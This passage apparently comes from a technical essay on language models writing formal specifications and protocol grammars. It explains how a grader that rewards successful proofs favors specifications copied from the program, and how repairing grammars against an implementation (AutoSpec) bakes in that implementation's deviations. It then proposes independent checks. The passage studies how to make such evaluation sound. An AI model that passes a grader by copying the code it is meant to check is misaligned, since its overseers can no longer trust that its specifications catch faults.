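In one case, the model that saw only the code repeated the implementation's formula, and the verifier proved it immediately. The model that worked from the requirement wrote a recursive definition that may have been closer to the requirement, but the verifier could not prove that the code matched it. A grader who rewards successful proofs would therefore favor specifications that copy the program. These programs were all correct, but a specification copied from a faulty program would contain the fault.

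Testing against an implementation can introduce the same problem more gradually. Liu and colleagues' AutoSpec writes grammars for five text-based protocols, including the email protocols SMTP, POP3 and IMAP. It generates messages from each grammar, runs them against an implementation, and has a model repair the grammar where the two differ. The final grammars covered 92.8% of client and 80.2% of server message types, and real systems accepted 81.5% of the generated messages. The repairs correct real errors, but they can also copy the implementation's deviations from the standard into the grammar. A grader who then used that grammar to judge the same implementation would miss those deviations. ParCleanse reduces this risk by rechecking the RFC before it changes a rule.

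A grader can remove the most direct circularity by finalizing the description before anyone writes the parser. Using different models to write the two is weaker protection, because both models were probably trained on the same RFCs and open-source parsers and may misinterpret a vague sentence in the same way. At least one check has to come from a source independent of both models, such as test vectors, recorded traffic or a reviewer who has read the standard.
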